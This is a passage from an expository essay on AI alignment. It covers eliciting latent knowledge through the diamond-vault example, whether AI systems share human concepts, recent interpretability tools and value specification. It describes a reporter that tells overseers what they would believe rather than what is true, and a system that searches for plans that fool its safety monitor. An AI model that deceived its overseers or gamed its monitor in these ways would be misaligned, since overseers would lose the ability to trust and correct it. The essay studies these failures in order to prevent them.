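This reply works for minds that have problems at the same scale, but we can't infer from it the scales at which a superhuman system will work. A system that ran a fusion reactor would probably need the concepts of temperature and pressure, as its human engineers do, but could do the whole job without the concepts "dog" or "promise". Whether it also had those concepts would depend on what else its developers had trained it to do.

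## How much sharing oversight and value specification need

A system can share a concept with people and still give them wrong answers about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) works through an example in which an AI system guards a diamond.

### The diamond vault

The vault has too many sensors and machines for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's main part is a predictor, which predicts what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions, given the current footage. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But some sequences produce good-looking footage by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera.

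The predictor presumably contains information about the tampering, since it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show. So the owner adds a second output, called the reporter, to the network to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases simple enough that they're sure of the answer, and hope it will also be right in cases they can't judge.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds where the diamond is according to the predictor's model and reports that location. The human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted footage would believe and reports that belief.

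| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens, then takes it | Yes | Gone | Gone |
| A thief alters the camera's signal undetectably, then takes it | No | Gone | Safe |

When the training labels are correct, both reporters get every case right, so the data don't favour the direct translator. If people make mistakes, the data favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 10,000 cases and a fake diamond fools them in 20. The human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and scores 100% against their labels, while the direct translator scores 99.8%.

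Better data help less than one might expect. If one person secretly planned the tampering and then supplied the true labels, the data would penalize a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer. But they wouldn't penalize a reporter that imitates the most careful reasoning people are capable of, and that reporter would still miss an attack based on physics nobody knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but Christiano and colleagues think the predictor might learn some things much more efficiently than any assistant could explain them.

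### What sharing would fix

Suppose the predictor has a variable for "the diamond is in the vault" that a linear probe can read. The direct translator is then very simple, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. A training penalty for complexity would therefore favour the direct translator.

This stops working if the predictor's concepts are different enough from ours. The human simulator's complexity depends only on people, but the direct translator must include a definition of "diamond" in the predictor's terms. Suppose the human simulator takes a million bits to specify. The direct translator might take a thousand bits for a predictor that represents the world as objects and ten million for one that represents it as atoms, so the penalty would favour honesty only in the first case.

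Even perfect sharing of concepts might not be enough, because a predictor that models people well may also have a variable for "the owner will believe that the diamond is safe". If a linear probe can read both this variable and the one for whether the diamond is actually safe, a complexity penalty does not favor the second.

Christiano and colleagues also consider rewarding reporters that rely on what the predictor computes early, since the theft happens before the camera records its aftermath. In their counterexample, a thief first rigs the camera so that nobody could ever notice a theft, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond, so the owner's belief is settled before the diamond's fate.

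The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, describes another idea. It uses pairs of worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by tracking some irrelevant difference between the worlds.

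### A tree, and what people call a tree

The same ambiguity affects ordinary words. People decide whether something is a tree by a mental procedure that a good fake can fool. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* argues that a model trained on human text will learn this procedure because it predicts what people write. Training on text puts much less pressure on the model to learn which things are actually trees, which the post tentatively defines as whatever people would settle on after studying enough biology. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) makes a related claim, that language models mimic people's compressed picture of the world rather than the world itself.

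Telling the model "I mean an actual tree" doesn't help, because the model must interpret those words too, and could take them to mean "whatever people call an actual tree." A commenter suggested that feedback from people in a real environment would teach the model the difference. The author replied that someone could cut down the tree and put up a papier-mâché one, and the feedback would be the same.

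The hope described in the post is that a capable model will track actual trees because they are useful for predicting other things. This seems likely for trees and diamonds. A papier-mâché tree turns to pulp in the rain, so a predictor that confused it with a real one would make mistakes. A capable predictor with varied enough data should therefore represent both the tree and what people call a tree, but people still need a way to ask about the right one.

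### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth tries to explain why he is more hopeful than Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis and expects AI systems to think in alien concepts wherever it matters. Wentworth puts the chance that AI systems will think this way at roughly 10 to 20%. If they did, he would find a 99% chance of doom reasonable, because goals and instructions stated in human concepts wouldn't carry over reliably to the AI.

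He illustrates this with a system that models the whole world as quantum fields. It can predict people because it simulates them, but it never reasons with human concepts, so someone would have to specify its goal in terms of fields. Nobody expects such a system to exist, because recording the general quantum state of just 300 two-level particles takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the example shows that a system could predict people without using their concepts.

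A commenter objected that such a system must still read human words out of its simulation. To predict the next word of a philosopher's book, it has to simulate the philosopher and then find the word in the simulated fields. Training would give it constant practice at this, so people could ask the simulated philosopher a moral question and get the answer in English.

Another commenter replied that training checks the answer only while there is a real text to compare it with. The system might have learned to track sound waves in one part of the philosopher's study, or the memory of the computer that stores the book. After the philosopher leaves the room, those fields no longer contain any philosophy. The first commenter answered that this is a failure to generalize, which systems with familiar concepts can also have, and that developers routinely test for such failures on held-out data.

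The first commenter is right that these are separate problems. But even if the system reads out words perfectly, people learn only what the philosopher would say. In the vault, a simulated owner watching the simulated footage will say the diamond is safe. The objection shows that a human simulator is available, but people need a direct translator.

Yudkowsky replied that he wouldn't be surprised to find identifiable thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on how a mind works, such as "easy to understand". He suspects that he and Wentworth disagree more about whether machine learning can reliably aim a system at any chosen goal, even when a good translation exists. Wentworth answered that he also doubts it can. So they may differ less about physical concepts than the post suggests, and more about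 human values, which Yudkowsky thinks depend heavily on how human minds work.

### What oversight needs

People can watch for trouble only if they can read the relevant concept and the system uses the variable they read. Christiano and colleagues' informal test for whether a model knows a fact requires that some feature of its computation correlate reliably with the fact and that this correlation be what improves the model's performance, which is close to requiring that the model use the feature. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which a network uses a world model if its computation can be split into two steps, from the input to the state of the world model and from that state to the output. The paper adds conditions to exclude cases where this follows trivially from the data or the task.

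A variable that has no effect on a network's output can still be useful for monitoring while it is accurate, as a thermometer is useful to a doctor without affecting the fever. But nothing in training keeps it accurate, so it may stop matching the facts when conditions change. Training does correct errors in a variable that the predictor uses, because they make its predictions worse. People also have to check that the system uses the variable for the behaviour they care about, as the Spanish passage in Claude's experiments showed.

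A concept that is readable and used is enough for oversight only while nothing selects for plans that pass the monitor. Under such selection, oversight needs a robust concept. Suppose the reporter wrongly calls one plan in 10,000 safe. If the system chooses a plan without regard to the reporter, the risk is 0.01%. If it searches 100,000 plans for one that the reporter approves, it will find about ten that fool the reporter, and it may choose one of those because tampering is easier than guarding a diamond. People run a similar search when they keep retraining a system until the monitor raises no alarms.

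### What ontology identification needs

To identify a concept in a system's ontology, people must be able to find a translation with the data and computing power they have, and to tell it apart from a human simulator. The translation needn't be linear, but its existence alone isn't enough, because a translation exists even for a system that merely stores its raw data.

The difficulty depends on how the two ontologies differ. The system may represent the world in smaller units than people do, such as atoms. It may also use larger ones, and forecast the course of a society from principles that don't involve individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy differences that people wouldn't recognize as a change of level.

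Christiano and colleagues also discuss the hopeful possibility that the right translation will be obvious once people see it. If aliens gave us the code of a simulation that contains our world, we might match its parts to familiar objects within a few years, though discovering its rules ourselves would take far longer. But they want a method that works for any predictor, and a human simulator's answers also look right to people. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that such a method exists at about 50%.

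The translation only has to cover questions with clear answers. Suppose the owner asks a system that represents the world as fields whether this is the chair from a minute ago. The answer should be yes if nothing has happened to the chair, and clearly no if someone has swapped it for a copy, because then it looks the same for a different reason. The translation doesn't have to settle whether a ship is still the same ship after its planks have been replaced one by one.

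*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes using the human simulator to model what evaluators believe when they judge an AI system. If people couldn't notice some feature of the system's behaviour, the model of their beliefs should leave it out too. This approach requires a linear translation from a capable model's representations to human concepts. As evidence for one, the paper cites findings that current models represent many human concepts linearly.

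### Translations in real models since 2025

In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, a commenter claimed that sparse autoencoders had pretty conclusively settled the matter in Wentworth's favour, because most of the features they found in large models were obvious to people. The first author on OpenAI's paper about sparse autoencoders in GPT-4 disagreed. For example, a feature in GPT-2 that seemed to mean "stop" turned out to mean "don't stop". When researchers replaced GPT-4's internal numbers with an autoencoder's version built from 16 million features, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about 10% of the computing power.

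Newer methods translate a model's internal numbers into sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model, called an oracle, that answers questions about another model's internal numbers. Researchers insert those numbers into the oracle's input beside a question, and train it on questions with known answers, such as which words came next. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle may fail to mention a concept that is present in the numbers, so its omission doesn't show that the concept is absent.

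Natural language autoencoders don't need questions with known answers. One language model describes an internal state in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Training minimizes the squared distance between the original state h and its reconstruction ĥ (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026). The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which works like the r² of the AlphaZero probes.

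A good score shows that the description contains information about the state, but not that the description is true. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), these descriptions contain false claims about the text the model has read, and further training doesn't make such claims less frequent.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a more basic problem, which is that the descriptions may not reflect what the model knows. Other researchers have found that one can solve existing tests of such methods from the conversation alone, and that the describing model often reports its own knowledge instead of the other model's. Another study found that publicly released autoencoders largely summarize their input. In the vault example, a summary of the footage would state that the diamond is safe, so these methods may be closer to the human simulator than to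 the direct translator.

That study also paired one model's describer with another model's reconstructor. The descriptions remained usable, but performance fell by an amount equal to roughly 20 to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Shared concepts could explain why the descriptions carried over, but so could the descriptions being summaries of the same text.

Asking a model directly what it believes works better than one might expect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about a case from many of its responses, then tests how well a single stated probability can replace them. For the best models, the stated probability recovers over 90% of the predictive performance, while weak models do much worse. It is encouraging that statements match behaviour best in the most capable models. But the study infers beliefs from outputs, and if a model's responses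 all followed what people would believe, they would agree with each other perfectly and still omit what the model knows.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to act as if an ideal evaluator were watching. This might draw out knowledge that ordinary evaluators can't check. But the model could instead extrapolate to a very careful human evaluator, and undetectable tampering would still fool that evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines honesty formally, using diagrams of which variables influence which. It warns that an agent could naturally generalize to giving answers that people would judge to be true, which may differ from what the agent believes.

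### What value specification needs

A concept used in a goal must be robust, because a system pursuing that goal will look for whatever best satisfies its own version of the concept. As with the optimised images, agreement on ordinary cases is weak evidence of agreement on the cases such a search will find. One commenter on Wentworth's post distinguishes an AI system that can predict how people would judge an outcome from one that has their judgement as its goal. As in the pixel game, a system could learn human concepts to predict people's judgements without using those concepts in its goal.

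Another commenter objects that people also learn their values in separate, opaque brains and still cooperate. That's true, but people have similar brains and roughly similar power, and they can usually correct each other. A system far more powerful than its overseers could act on a small difference in values before anyone corrected it.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to avoid specifying "good". They assume people can get honest answers to mundane questions about possible futures, such as whether they ate and whether anyone tampered with their brains. Each person then picks the version of themselves tomorrow that they would most trust to make further decisions. That version picks the next, and so on, until a later version understands enough to judge the far future.

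This replaces one very difficult concept with several easier ones, such as "fed" and "not manipulated", which must still be robust. Errors can also add up. If each choice had an independent 0.1% chance of going badly wrong, a chain of 1,000 choices would have a 63% chance of at least one error. Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could send the process off course, but point out that people take a similar risk, since their choices today affect who they become tomorrow.

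### Whether "good" is like temperature

There is a decent case that AI systems will share human moral concepts. A commenter on Wentworth's post expects any efficient model of people to include their values, because predicting people by treating them as if they pursue goals takes little computation. Such a model may also include the values people would hold after more thought. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes, and knowing what people are trying to work out may help a system predict what they'll say. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* reports that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, has led some people to believe that training can find a fairly general, possibly natural concept of good.

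On the other side, a commenter on that post argues that human moral instincts evolved in intelligent primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals. Intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might have very different moral instincts. Someone else replied that instincts aren't concepts, since people understand both selfishness and altruism without being completely selfish or completely altruistic. This is a fair reason to think a system could understand "good", but not to think it would use the concept in its own plans.

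People's behaviour may also fit more than one set of values. A thermostat's normal behaviour fits the goal of keeping its sensor, the room or the whole world at 20 degrees. Similarly, someone who wants to survive but drives every day might misjudge the risk, or might value other things more. One reply was that, unlike with thermostats, there are facts about what people want, even if these are hard to infer. If so, a system could learn a good deal from brains and evolutionary history as well as behaviour, but it would still have to decide which actions were mistakes.

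Temperature is easier because anyone can measure it from any large enough chunk of a gas. Some harms are similar. A broken leg shows up in an X-ray and in how the person walks, and a doctor with unfamiliar values would still find it. Humiliation leaves fewer independent signs and depends more on what the person cares about. Two people often agree on whether an act is good because they grew up with similar norms, so their agreement may reveal what their culture approves of, which is again what people call good.

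"Good" is therefore less likely than temperature to be shared in a robust form, and bodily harm is probably somewhere in between. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves open whether the concept of good in models like Claude 3 Opus is natural or depends on how developers trained them. If it depends on training, a change in training could make it differ from ours.
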